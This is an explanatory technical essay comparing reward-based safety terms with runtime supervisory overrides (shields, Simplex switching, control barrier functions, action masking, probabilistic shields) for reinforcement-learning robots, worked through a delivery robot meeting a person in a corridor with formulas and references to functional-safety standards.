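# Supervisory overrides and safety terms in the reward: two ways to keep a learning agent safe at run time

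## Learning agents, safety functions and kinds of guarantee

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns by trial and error to prefer the actions that bring more reward. Engineers now apply it to machines that move among people, such as cars, drones and delivery robots, where some errors can injure people. Safe reinforcement learning addresses this problem with two designs. In one, a supervisor separate from the learning system checks what the machine is about to do and takes control when it detects danger. In the other, the reward itself penalises unsafe behaviour, for example through a deduction whenever the machine comes close to a person, so that it learns to keep its distance.

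Supervisory overrides and safety terms in the reward act at different times and support different kinds of claim. Comparing them means little unless the comparison specifies which kind of claim is at stake.

### A robot and a person in a corridor

A delivery robot might drive down a corridor at 1.5 metres per second while a person ten metres ahead walks towards it at 1.6. They would meet in just over three seconds. The robot can brake, steer to one side, or carry on and rely on the person to move out of the way.

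The *state* is the information the robot acts on: its own position and speed, the distance to the person, and the person's speed. An *action* is a command to the motors, issued perhaps ten times a second. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and is usually a neural network. The *reward* is a number the designer assigns to what happens, such as 100 points for delivering the parcel and a deduction of 0.1 for every tenth of a second on the way. A *learning agent* is a system whose policy comes from training on such rewards. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a loop in which the agent observes the state, uses its policy to select an action, receives a reward and the next state, and learns from this feedback.

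The standard mathematical model of the loop is the Markov decision process, in which the present state and action alone fix the probabilities of the next state. If the state does not record that the person is looking at a phone, the model can only treat the person's next step as chance. Training then searches for the policy π with the highest expected sum of rewards, which Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write as

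$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $R$ the reward. The symbol γ stands for the *discount factor*, a number that settles how much later rewards count. At γ = 0 the agent considers only the immediate reward and at γ = 1 it considers all future rewards equally, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains.

The choice of γ matters in the corridor. At ten decisions a second, a collision three seconds away is thirty steps ahead. A deduction for that collision keeps 74% of its weight in the sum with γ = 0.99, but only 4% with γ = 0.9. At the lower value, driving straight on from ten metres barely reduces the agent's sum until the person is much closer.

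*Training* is the phase in which the algorithm adjusts the policy. The agent has to explore, which means trying actions, including bad ones, before it has learned their consequences. *Deployment* is the phase in which the robot does its job, usually with the policy frozen. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning offers no safety guarantee in either phase. Developers can do much of the training in simulation, where a collision hurts nobody, but an agent that trains or fine-tunes in a real corridor needs protection from the first step onward.

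The reward above contains nothing about people, so a policy trained on it will avoid the walker only so far as a collision delays the parcel. Before adding a safeguard, the designer has to decide what counts as harm, because a person can walk into a robot that is standing still. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), designers in practice often settle for "legal" or "passive" safety, under which violations that others make inevitable do not count against the machine. A workable version for the corridor is that the robot must never touch a person while it is moving.

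### The control system and the safety function

The vocabulary engineers use for machine safety is older than learning machines, but it fits the robot well. The general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005) is its introductory part. In the standard, safety means freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or damage to health. *Functional* safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. For example, a sensor in the windings of an electric motor that cuts the power before the motor overheats provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation may protect against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it works without responding to an input. On the delivery robot, a soft bumper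 corresponds to the insulation, and a distance sensor that triggers the brakes corresponds to the motor's sensor.

A *safety function* is a function meant "to achieve or maintain a safe state" with respect to a specific hazardous event, according to the standard quoted in *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022). Egawa and Mariani distinguish the equipment, the control system that runs it, and the safety function. In the corridor, these are the wheels and motors, the policy that drives them, and whatever stops the wheels when something goes wrong.

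In an emergency stop, the simplest case, someone presses a button that cuts power to the motors and engages a brake. In a protective stop, a sensor triggers the same response. Neither stop helps choose the route, and both work the same way whether the robot steers by hand-written rules or a neural network. A stationary robot is in a safe state, at least by the definition of harm above. But cutting a drone's motors in flight would make it crash, so Könighofer and colleagues mention landing as well as braking as a predefined fallback action.

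Separation of this kind is common, but the standard does not require it. IEC explains that a control system may carry out safety functions itself, in which case it counts as a safety-related system and must be engineered with matching rigour. If the robot's trained tendency to keep away from people is the only thing protecting those in the corridor, then the neural network is the safety-related system. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, covers both this arrangement and the use of a conventional safety function to guard equipment under AI control.

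Every safety function has two requirements, one for what it does and one for how reliably it does it. IEC's example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The analysis might find that the brake has to act before anyone can lift the cover by more than 5 millimetres, and that the blade has to stop within one second. These figures specify what the function does. Its *safety integrity* is the probability that it works when needed. An overview by IEC (2022) lists four integrity levels, the lowest reducing risk by 10 to 100 times and the highest by 10,000 to 100,000 times. In its worked example, a hazard that would kill someone about once in ten years does so about once in 800 years when a safety function reduces the risk by a factor of 80.

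So even an emergency stop has a failure rate, and a mathematical proof about an override does not remove it. The proof covers only the function as specified, so it does not rule out failures caused by a broken brake cable or an incomplete specification. Specification mistakes are common. In a study of 34 incidents involving control systems, cited in the overview, investigators traced 44% of the failures primarily to the specification.

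### Three approaches to a safe learning agent

Könighofer and colleagues divide safe reinforcement learning into three approaches. A designer can shape the reward to encourage safe actions, add a cost function alongside the reward, or block unsafe actions at run time.

Shaping the reward means adding a *safety term* to it, such as a deduction of one point for every step the robot spends within a metre of a person. The deduction goes into the same sum as the points for the parcel and the lost time, and the agent treats it like any other points. It will therefore pass close to a person if doing so loses three points but saves five elsewhere.

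In constrained optimisation, the designer uses a second cost function to count the steps spent within a metre separately from the reward, and requires the expected count to stay under a limit. The agent collects as much reward as it can within that limit. A faster delivery can no longer make up for risk beyond the limit, but the agent can still take as much risk as the limit allows.

Blocking does not change the reward. A supervisor checks the state, or the agent's proposed action, against a model of what can happen next, and replaces the action if it could lead to harm. Researchers call this supervisor a shield, a safety filter or run-time assurance, and its intervention an override. Könighofer and colleagues stress that the shield's specification is independent of the agent's learning objective. If the owner later decides that parcels are urgent and doubles the reward for speed, the shield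 stays the same, but a safety term would need retuning.

A designer can combine the approaches. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends soft reward shaping during training and a hard filter during execution.

### What a claim of safety can mean

The two approaches correspond only loosely to different strengths of guarantee, and the common classifications sort methods by guarantee. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels: a system always satisfies its safety constraints, satisfies them with a given probability, or is merely encouraged to satisfy them. The lowest level includes both a penalty in the objective and a limit on an expected cost. This is too coarse for comparing designs, because only the limit is a definite claim about what the policy will do, one that can be true or false.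 It is better to separate the two, which gives four strengths of claim.

A safety term on its own gives no formal guarantee, either in training or in deployment. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the agent can be unsafe in training, especially early on, and then mostly converges to a safer policy. Tests can still provide evidence of safety. A thousand test runs without a collision suggest, at 95% confidence, a collision rate below about three in a thousand runs, provided that deployment resembles the test. That statistical estimate may be enough for a low-stakes application.

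**A bound on the average.** Here the claim is that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d,$$

where $c$ is the cost of a step and $d$ the limit. Suppose that a collision costs 1, everything else costs 0, and the limit is 0.1 collisions per run. A robot that hits someone in one run out of ten and drives perfectly in the other nine meets this limit exactly. At fifty deliveries a day it causes five collisions a day without ever breaking the constraint. A robot that hits ten people in one run out of a hundred meets the limit too, since the average cannot tell the two apart.

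Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) state in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the probability of at least one unsafe state in a run is at most the expected number of unsafe states. A limit of 0.1 expected collisions per run therefore keeps the chance of a collision in each run at or below 10%. A designer who wants a chance of at most one in ten thousand can set the limit to 0.0001, but even estimating whether the policy complies then takes tens of thousands of runs. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) argues that limits on expected cumulative cost are an indirect and often ineffective way to bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

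Many of these methods discount costs as well as rewards, but the inequality assumes no discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a collision ten seconds into the run counts as 0.37 of a collision, so a policy that collides at that point in 27% of its runs still satisfies a limit of 0.1.

Wachi and colleagues record whether each algorithm guarantees safety during training or only after convergence, when training has settled on a final policy. Methods that limit an expected cumulative cost and learn by interaction typically guarantee safety only after convergence, though an algorithm called DOPE does so in both phases. For several of the best-known methods of this kind, including constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the survey lists no theoretical safety guarantee, even though the problem they are designed to solve includes a safety constraint.

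**A bound on probability.** The claim is now that

$$\Pr(\text{the run reaches an unsafe state}) \le p.$$

The probability can apply to each time step or to a whole run, depending on the paper, so readers have to check which is meant. Brunke and colleagues state it for each time step. If a robot stays safe with probability 99.9% at every step, and the steps are independent, it has a 45% chance of at least one violation in a one-minute run of 600 steps. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use $p$ to limit the chance of *ever* reaching an unsafe state during the run.

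Könighofer and colleagues use yet another reading. Their probabilistic shield permits an action if the risk would stay below the threshold provided the agent behaved as safely as possible from then on. Their own example shows the weakness of this rule. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 over four steps, and an action fails with probability 0.1 each time. The shield permits the action at every step, since the agent could always be careful afterwards. An agent that takes the action all four times fails in 34% of cases.

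A bound on probability can cover both phases. The theorem of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues holds for any policy the agent follows inside the shield, even an untrained one, provided the designers know the safety dynamics, that is, the probabilities with which actions lead towards unsafe states. But the bound applies to each run, and training consists of very many runs. With $p$ at 1%, ten thousand training runs could include a hundred collisions without contradicting the theorem. Whether that is acceptable depends on where the runs take place.

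A **hard guarantee** is a proof that no violation occurs as long as the stated assumptions hold. To obtain one, Könighofer and colleagues treat the environment as an opponent and permit only actions after which the agent can stay safe whatever the opponent does. They ignore probabilities, so an unlikely move by the walker counts as much as a likely one. Krasowski and colleagues reserve the term *provably safe reinforcement learning* for methods whose hard guarantee covers both training and operation. They leave aside methods that verify a policy after training, which protect only deployment.

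Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield's guarantees are always relative to its model of the world. If the model of the corridor assumes that nobody moves faster than 1.6 metres per second, the guarantee does not cover a child who runs faster than that. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that provably safe methods are not applicable where no adequate model exists.

Stronger guarantees also tend to reduce performance, which is the main reason people settle for probabilistic ones. Wachi and colleagues note that policies under almost-sure constraints usually earn less reward than policies under constraints on an average, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes unconditional guarantees as often too conservative. A robot that has to allow for every possible lunge by every passer-by will stand still for much of the day.

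### When each measure acts

A safety term normally does nothing at run time, so comparing it with an override as a runtime measure needs care.

During training, each step within a metre of a person deducts one point from the robot's total reward, and the algorithm adjusts the neural network's weights so that such steps become rarer. Once deployed, the robot receives no deductions. The network turns the state into a motor command, and the safety term affects that command only through the weights learned in training. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same limit during training, when soft-constraint methods do not explicitly alter the agent's actions as it explores but aim for a policy that eventually complies. If the robot meets a person pushing a hospital bed, and training included no such case, the learned behaviour may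 or may not carry over. Krasowski and colleagues point to evidence that reinforcement-learning agents struggle in deployment with states unlike those in their training, even when the designer defined the reward correctly.

With an override, by contrast, a supervisor checks the current state and command each time the robot acts. The check can still be wrong if the supervisor's sensor misses the bed or its model doesn't include beds, but an engineer can inspect it separately from the network.

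A shield may come with a proof that a safety term lacks, but a safety term can produce better behaviour in some respects. A shield leaves safe actions alone, so a robot protected only by a shield may drive straight at the walker until the last moment when it can still brake in time, then stop abruptly. A robot trained with a penalty for closeness may slow down and move aside from ten metres away. Most people would rather share a corridor with the second robot.

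A fair comparison therefore has to cover whole systems, for instance a policy trained with a penalty and running alone against a policy running under a supervisor. Researchers also need to report whether the supervisor was active during training, because an agent trained under an override may have learned something different from one trained without it. If the robot keeps learning after deployment, the safety term becomes active again, but the penalty for passing too close comes only after the robot has done so and can change only its later behavior.

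## How a supervisor detects danger and takes control

A supervisor has three parts, according to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), a tutorial on the mathematics behind such systems. A *fallback policy* is behavior that keeps the machine safe. A *monitor* checks whether the fallback could still keep the machine safe after the agent's proposed action, and an *intervention scheme* determines what the machine does if the check fails. On the delivery robot, the fallback can be as simple as braking to a stop. The monitor is harder to build because it must detect danger early enough for braking to work.

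### Why a check of the present state comes too late

Suppose the robot is driving at 1.5 m/s towards a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, and the supervisor brakes as soon as the person is within one metre. The robot needs 0.2 seconds to process the sensor reading and apply the brakes, and in that time the gap shrinks by 0.62 metres. The robot then slows at 1 m/s², but the remaining 0.38 metres close in another eighth of a second, and it hits the person at about 1.4 m/s. The person was still unharmed when the supervisor triggered the brakes, but braking could no longer prevent the collision.

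Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, use the term *admissible set* for the states that violate no safety constraint. Near the edge of this set lie states from which every available action leads out of it. The supervisor therefore has to keep the robot in a smaller set, the *recoverable set*, from which some sequence of actions avoids harm for good. Formally, it is the largest set $\mathcal{R}$ of states with two properties:

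- no state in $\mathcal{R}$ is itself harmful;
- in every state of $\mathcal{R}$ there is at least one action after which the next state is again in $\mathcal{R}$, whatever the person does.

The second condition has to mention $\mathcal{R}$ itself. The definition printed by Hamilton and colleagues omits it and requires only that the next state be admissible. A robot driving at full speed half a metre from the walker would meet that requirement, because a tenth of a second later it would still be 19 centimetres away and would not have touched anyone.

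Control engineers call $\mathcal{R}$ the maximal control-invariant safe set, and computer scientists who treat the environment as an opponent call it the winning region. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that from any state outside $\mathcal{R}$, no policy that chooses its actions from the current state alone can stay safe forever with probability 1.

In practice a supervisor usually works with less than the full set because it relies on one particular fallback. A robot moving at full speed three metres from the walker can't stop in time, but it might still escape into a doorway. If braking is the only fallback, the supervisor has to treat that state as unsafe and intervene before the robot reaches it. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the guarantee holds for any fallback whose success the monitor can predict, but a weak fallback confines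 the system to a smaller set of states and forces more interventions.

### The proof

The hard guarantee follows by induction over time steps. An action is *verified* in state $s$ if every next state it could lead to lies in $\mathcal{R}$. The supervisor lets verified actions through and replaces any other action with a verified one.

1. The robot starts in $\mathcal{R}$. This is an assumption.
2. Suppose the robot is in $\mathcal{R}$ at step $t$. If the agent's action is verified, the next state is in $\mathcal{R}$, because that is what the check established. If it is not, the supervisor substitutes a verified action. One exists, by the second property of $\mathcal{R}$, and it too leads to a state in $\mathcal{R}$.
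3. So the robot is in $\mathcal{R}$ at every step, and $\mathcal{R}$ contains no harmful state.

Krasowski and colleagues prove their version in the same way. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so it holds even if the policy is untrained, badly trained or different from yesterday's. This makes it suitable for a learning agent. An online check only has to deal with the machine's current state. The alternative is to verify the policy in advance for every state it could encounter. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, considers this infeasible for many such tasks, because it would require listing every traffic situation a car might encounter and repeating the verification after every policy update.

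The monitor can use an approximation of $\mathcal{R}$ that makes it reject some safe actions, as long as it never accepts an unsafe one. Krasowski and colleagues describe how designers ensure this by overestimating the set of states that an action could lead to. For the corridor, the monitor might assume that the person can move up to 16 centimetres in any direction in a tenth of a second. Real people will use only a fraction of that range, so the robot will brake more often than necessary. The proof also assumes that the model covers everything relevant, that the sensors are right and that the brakes work.

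### The separation distance in the corridor

For a robot that can only brake, the recoverable set has a simple formula. Let $v$ be the robot's speed, $v_h$ the person's speed, $T_r$ the reaction time and $a$ the deceleration. Stopping takes $T_r + v/a$ seconds, and in the worst case the person keeps approaching all that time. The robot can avoid touching the person while it is moving if the distance between them is at least

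$$S(v) = v_h\Big(T_r + \frac{v}{a}\Big) + vT_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The robot, moving at 1.5 metres per second, needs 0.2 seconds to react and 1.5 seconds to brake. In those 1.7 seconds the person walks 2.72 metres. The robot travels 0.30 metres before its brakes act and 1.125 metres while braking. The total is 4.145 metres, roughly four times the naive supervisor's threshold, and the person's walking accounts for two thirds of it.

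The recoverable set for this fallback consists of all states in which the distance is at least $S(v)$ or the robot is standing still. Once the brakes are on, the distance still required is $v_h v/a + v^2/(2a)$. This requirement shrinks at the same rate as the gap between robot and walker, so a robot that starts braking in time has enough distance until it stops.

The supervisor checks ten times a second, so it must also allow for how much the gap will close before the next check. From ten metres, the gap closes by 31 centimetres per step. After 1.7 seconds it is 4.73 metres, and one more step at full speed would leave 4.42 metres, which is enough room to stop. At 1.8 seconds, another step would leave only 4.11 metres, which is too little, so the supervisor brakes. The robot stops 28 centimetres from the person.

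Industrial safety engineers call this method *speed and separation monitoring*. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, describe how it entered the rulebook. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, did not yet deal with robots that share a workspace with people, and a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, filled the gap in 2016. According to ISO (2025), the International Organization for Standardization, the current edition of ISO 10218-2 takes in most of the specification's requirements, and it has a binding annex on separation distance. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the specification's formula:

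$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

The first three terms, computed above, are the person's movement, the robot's movement during its reaction time, and its stopping distance. The other three are margins, which the 4.1 metres does not include. $C$ allows for how far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. The walking speed of 1.6 metres per second is also conventional. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites it as a constant from a related standard, ISO 13855, which sets 2 metres per second for a reaching hand or arm.

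The delivery robot example uses this rule only by analogy. ISO 10218-2 does not cover service robots in places open to the public, and a hospital or office corridor would often be such a place.

Solved for speed instead of distance, the rule becomes a speed limit that tightens as the person approaches. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, state it as

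$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT_r)^2 + 2a(d - C)} - aT_r - v_h,$$

where $d$ is the current distance and $C$ now stands for all the margins together. Without margins, the delivery robot may drive at 1.5 metres per second at 4.1 metres, 1.1 at three metres, 0.77 at two and 0.34 at one. At 32 centimetres, the distance a person walks during the robot's reaction time, the limit is zero.

Better brakes shorten these distances. The robot arm in the experiments by Parma and colleagues reacts in 0.15 seconds and brakes at 2.5 m/s². By the same formula, it would need 1.9 metres to stop at the delivery robot's speed, plus the researchers' 25-centimetre margin. Even so, in 15,000 seconds of simulated pick-and-place work beside a moving person, the arm under this speed limit averaged 15% of its planned speed.

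### When there is no formula

The corridor has few enough variables that a formula can describe its safe set. Hamilton and colleagues call this description *explicit*. In what they call an *implicit* description, the supervisor simulates the fallback at run time to see whether it would still work. An explicit set is faster to check, but hard to define without excluding many harmless states. An implicit set needs only a simulator and a fallback, but requires more computation at every step.

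*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) shows how an implicit check can support the same inductive proof. The supervisor always keeps a complete backup plan in memory, such as a sequence of braking commands that ends with the robot at rest. When the policy proposes a command, the supervisor

1. predicts the state after that command;
2. looks for a braking sequence from there that avoids harm all the way to a standstill;
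3. if it finds one, executes the policy's command and stores the new sequence as the backup plan;
4. if it finds none, executes the first command of the old plan and keeps the rest.

The robot always has a plan that has already passed the check. The search in the second step can fail even when a safe sequence exists. The robot then brakes unnecessarily, but the guarantee still holds. The plan must end in a state where the robot can remain safe indefinitely, which for the delivery robot means standing still, because a plan that only avoided collisions for the next two seconds could still lead to one in the third.

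### Switching to a fallback controller

The oldest of the common designs is the Simplex architecture from the 1990s. It has an *advanced controller*, which performs well but which nobody has verified, a simple *baseline controller* whose safety engineers have proved, and a decision module that switches between them. Only the baseline controller and the decision module need certification. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, explain the scheme and adapt it to neural networks. If $a_t^\pi$ is the action proposed by the policy, $\beta$ the baseline controller, $f$ the function that gives the next state and $\mathcal{R}_\beta$ the set of states from which the baseline controller preserves safety, then the machine executes

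$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_t^\pi & \text{if } f(s_t, a_t^\pi) \in \mathcal{R}_\beta \\ \beta(s_t) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Their own example is a rover that brakes as hard as it can. In front of a fixed obstacle, the rover is recoverable as long as its braking distance $v^2/(2a)$ is less than the distance to the obstacle. The delivery robot would need 1.1 metres to stop, and almost four times that if the obstacle were a person walking towards it and its brakes responded with a delay.

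Phan and colleagues list several ways to decide whether a proposed action is recoverable. The method that needs the least computation shrinks the recoverable set by the largest change any command could cause in one time step, and switches whenever the machine leaves the smaller set. If the delivery robot can also accelerate at 1 m/s², one step of acceleration uses up as much as 65 centimetres of margin, so this method would brake at 4.8 metres even if the policy had not proposed speeding up. Simulating the proposed command is more precise and lets a robot that is holding its speed continue to about 4.5 metres. If the next state is uncertain, the module can compute all the states reachable within one step and check whether any lies outside $\mathcal{R}_\beta$.

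Krasowski and colleagues found that supervisors in the literature replace an unsafe action either with one from a failsafe controller or with one drawn at random from the actions verified as safe. The random draw requires computing the set of safe actions, which can take too long when time is short and the situation is complicated. In that case, the failsafe controller is the only feasible option.

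### Handing control back

In the traditional Simplex design, the baseline controller keeps control forever once it has taken over. A delivery robot built this way would stop for the first person who came close and stand in the corridor until someone reset it.

Handing control back as soon as the alarm condition clears creates a different problem. Suppose a person has stopped three metres away to read a notice. The supervisor brakes until the robot is slow enough to satisfy the separation rule, then the policy resumes and accelerates until the supervisor brakes again. As this cycle repeats, the robot lurches down the corridor.

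The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues therefore uses a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it. In one version, the decision module simulates the policy for the next $T$ steps and returns control only if the supervisor would not have to take over again in that time. If the simulated robot sets off towards the reader and triggers the brake within three seconds, the fallback stays in charge. Once the reader has walked past, the simulation no longer triggers the brake and the policy drives again. The other, simpler version measures how far the current state is from the nearest state in which the supervisor would take over, and returns control once this distance exceeds a chosen value $\epsilon$.

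Neither choice affects safety, because the forward check still applies to every action the policy proposes after it regains control. A poor choice only makes the robot hesitant or jerky. In the experiments by Phan and colleagues, the exact values of $T$ and $\epsilon$ had little effect on the behaviour. Their architecture also retrains the network while the fallback is in control, to make another takeover less likely.

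### The smallest correction

Full braking is a heavy response to a command that was only slightly too fast. Krasowski and colleagues use the term *action projection* for designs that instead execute the safe action closest to the proposed one:

$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{\hat a}\ \mathrm{dist}(a, \hat a) \quad \text{subject to } \hat a \text{ being verified in state } s.$$

This requires a meaningful way to measure how far apart two actions are. Motor commands have one, but a list of options such as "wait", "use the lift" and "call for help" may not.

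The best-known way to carry out the projection uses a *control barrier function*. This is a function $h$ of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the corridor, $h$ can be the current distance minus the required one, so that with the robot's figures

$$h(d, v) = d - \big(0.32 + 1.8\,v + 0.5\,v^2\big).$$

The supervisor then demands that at every moment

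$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ a positive constant. Far from the boundary $h$ is large, and the robot may use up its margin quickly. As $h$ approaches zero, so does the permitted rate of loss, and at the boundary $h$ must not fall any further. A robot that starts with $h \ge 0$ and always meets the condition never crosses the boundary.

The distance changes at the rate $-(v + 1.6)$, and the speed at the rate $u$, the commanded acceleration. Inserting both into the condition gives

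$$-(v + 1.6) - (v + 1.8)\,u + \gamma h \ge 0.$$

The supervisor looks for the $u$ that minimises $(u - u_\pi)^2$, the squared deviation from the policy's command $u_\pi$, subject to this inequality. Minimising a squared quantity under linear constraints is a *quadratic program*, and computers solve small ones very fast. The controllers that Parma and colleagues tested run 500 times a second. With one command and one constraint, the answer can even be written down directly:

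$$u = \min\left(u_\pi,\ \frac{\gamma h - v - 1.6}{v + 1.8}\right).$$

With $\gamma = 1$ per second, when the robot is at ten metres and driving at 1.5 metres per second, the limit on $u$ is +0.83 m/s², so the policy may hold its speed. At 7.2 metres the limit reaches zero. A robot still driving at full speed at six metres would have to brake at 0.38 m/s². With $\gamma = 5$, the supervisor does not interfere until 4.8 metres and then brakes more sharply. The constant sets how early and how gently the correction begins, but does not move the boundary. On the boundary, a robot driving at 1.5 metres per second has to brake at 0.94 m/s², which its brakes can deliver. The constraint no longer applies once the robot is standing still, because it would otherwise make the robot back away from an approaching person.

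The simpler function $h = d - 1$, which just keeps the robot a metre from people, does not work because its rate of change, $-(v + 1.6)$, does not depend on the acceleration. The brakes affect the distance only after they have changed the speed, so the inequality contains nothing the supervisor can adjust. A usable barrier function must account for the stopping distance, so the designer has to work out a recoverable set first, because the quadratic program does not find one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists the conditions under which such a filter keeps a system in its safe set, including a valid barrier, valid dynamics and commands that can satisfy the inequality.

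If the robot can steer as well as brake, $u$ has two components, and the smallest correction may be a slight turn. A slight turn is often reasonable, but the filter minimises only the deviation from the command and does not account for where the turn leads. In simulations by Parma and colleagues, such a filter completed 994 laps of the task, against 41 under the plain speed limit, but it also pushed the arm well off its path. The researchers point out that such deviations can cause collisions with fixed equipment or confuse the person nearby. Their second controller can slow the arm along its planned path and must keep it within a tube around that path, which reduced the average deviation by 63%. Even a smallest-correction filter includes a switch to a fallback. When the constraints leave no solution, for example after a sensor delay, this controller brakes as hard as the motors permit.

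Switching and smallest-correction filters can protect the same set and still differ in how much they interfere. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares designs by the set of states in which each leaves the agent's command unchanged. By this measure, a barrier filter with $\gamma = 1$ is more intrusive in the corridor than a switching supervisor because it starts to act almost three metres earlier, though passers-by might well prefer the barrier filter.

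### Computing a shield backwards

Where the model has a finite number of states, a computer can find the recoverable set without any formula. Könighofer and colleagues describe the algorithm, which starts from the harmful states and works backwards. Let $D_0$ be the set of harmful states. In each round, the algorithm adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into the set found so far:

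$$D_{i+1} = D_i \cup \{\, s : \text{for every action } a \text{ some response } e \text{ leads from } s \text{ into } D_i \,\}.$$

It stops when a round adds nothing. All remaining states are recoverable.

A coarse model of the corridor is small enough to work through by hand. The corridor is divided into cells, and the state consists of the number of cells between the robot and the person and the robot's speed, which ranges from 0 to 3 cells per step. In each step, the robot raises its speed by one, lowers it by one or keeps it the same, then moves the number of cells given by its new speed. The person either stays put or comes one cell closer. Harm occurs if the gap falls to zero or below while the robot is moving.

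In the table, each number is the round in which the algorithm marks the state as dangerous, and a dash means the state is recoverable.

| Robot's speed | Gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 3 | Gap 4 | Gap 5 | Gap 6 | Gap 7 | Gap 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 0 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

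At speed 2 and gap 2, the robot can at best slow to 1 and move one cell. If the person steps forward, they meet while the robot is moving, so the first round marks this state. At speed 3 and gap 5, no collision can happen in the next step. But after the robot slows to 2, the gap may be 2, which is the state marked in the first round, so the second round marks this state too. At speed 3 and gap 6, slowing to 2 leaves a gap of at least 3, from which the robot can still stop. The third round marks no new states, so 25 of the 32 states are recoverable.

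In each state, the shield permits only the actions that cannot lead to a marked state. A robot at speed 2 and gap 6 may slow down or hold its speed, but it may not accelerate, because at speed 3 it could end up two cells from the person.

Könighofer and colleagues note that the running time grows only in proportion to the size of the model. But the model grows very quickly, because each additional person multiplies the number of states. The designer can make the model smaller by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety, such as the parcel's destination. The researchers report that current methods handle models with billions of states, though real applications may need far more.

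### Masking

With a complete list of safe actions in hand, the supervisor can intervene before the agent chooses instead of afterwards. Könighofer and colleagues call this *pre-shielding*, in contrast to *post-shielding*, which corrects an action the agent has already selected. Krasowski and colleagues call it *action masking*. In a policy that assigns a probability to each action, the mask sets the forbidden ones to zero and rescales the rest:

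$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \pi(b \mid s)} \quad \text{for } a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s),$$

where $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the list of actions the shield permits.

The state with speed 2 and gap 6 shows how the designs differ. Suppose the policy assigns a probability of 60% to accelerating, 30% to holding speed and 10% to slowing down, and it picks accelerating. A switching supervisor hands control to the fallback, which slows the robot down. Under projection, the robot holds its speed, because that is the permitted action nearest to accelerating. Masking removes accelerating before the policy chooses, so the policy holds speed with a probability of 75% and slows down with a probability of 25%. All three designs keep the robot in the recoverable set, so the proof covers each of them.

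Switching requires the supervisor to check only the proposed action, while masking requires it to check every possible action, which is easy for three options but much harder for a continuous range of speeds and steering angles. Krasowski and colleagues say they were the first to formulate masking for continuous actions. Masking also needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Several common algorithms have versions that do, according to Könighofer and colleagues, whereas a post-shield can work with almost any agent. The choice between switching and masking also affects how well the agent learns.

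### Shields that tolerate some risk

Treating the person as an opponent can leave the robot with very little freedom. A probabilistic shield instead uses estimated probabilities of what the person will do, and permits an action if the resulting risk is small enough.

The computation resembles the backward search, with numbers in place of marks. Let $x_k(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of harm within $k$ steps from state $s$. It is 1 in a harmful state, and in any other state $x_0(s) = 0$ and

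$$x_k(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, x_{k-1}(s').$$

The shield of Könighofer and colleagues permits an action if the minimal probability of harm over the $h$ steps after it is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$. They limit the horizon because even a tiny recurring risk adds up to near certainty over unlimited time, which would make the shield almost as strict as an absolute one. A natural horizon is the mission length or battery life.

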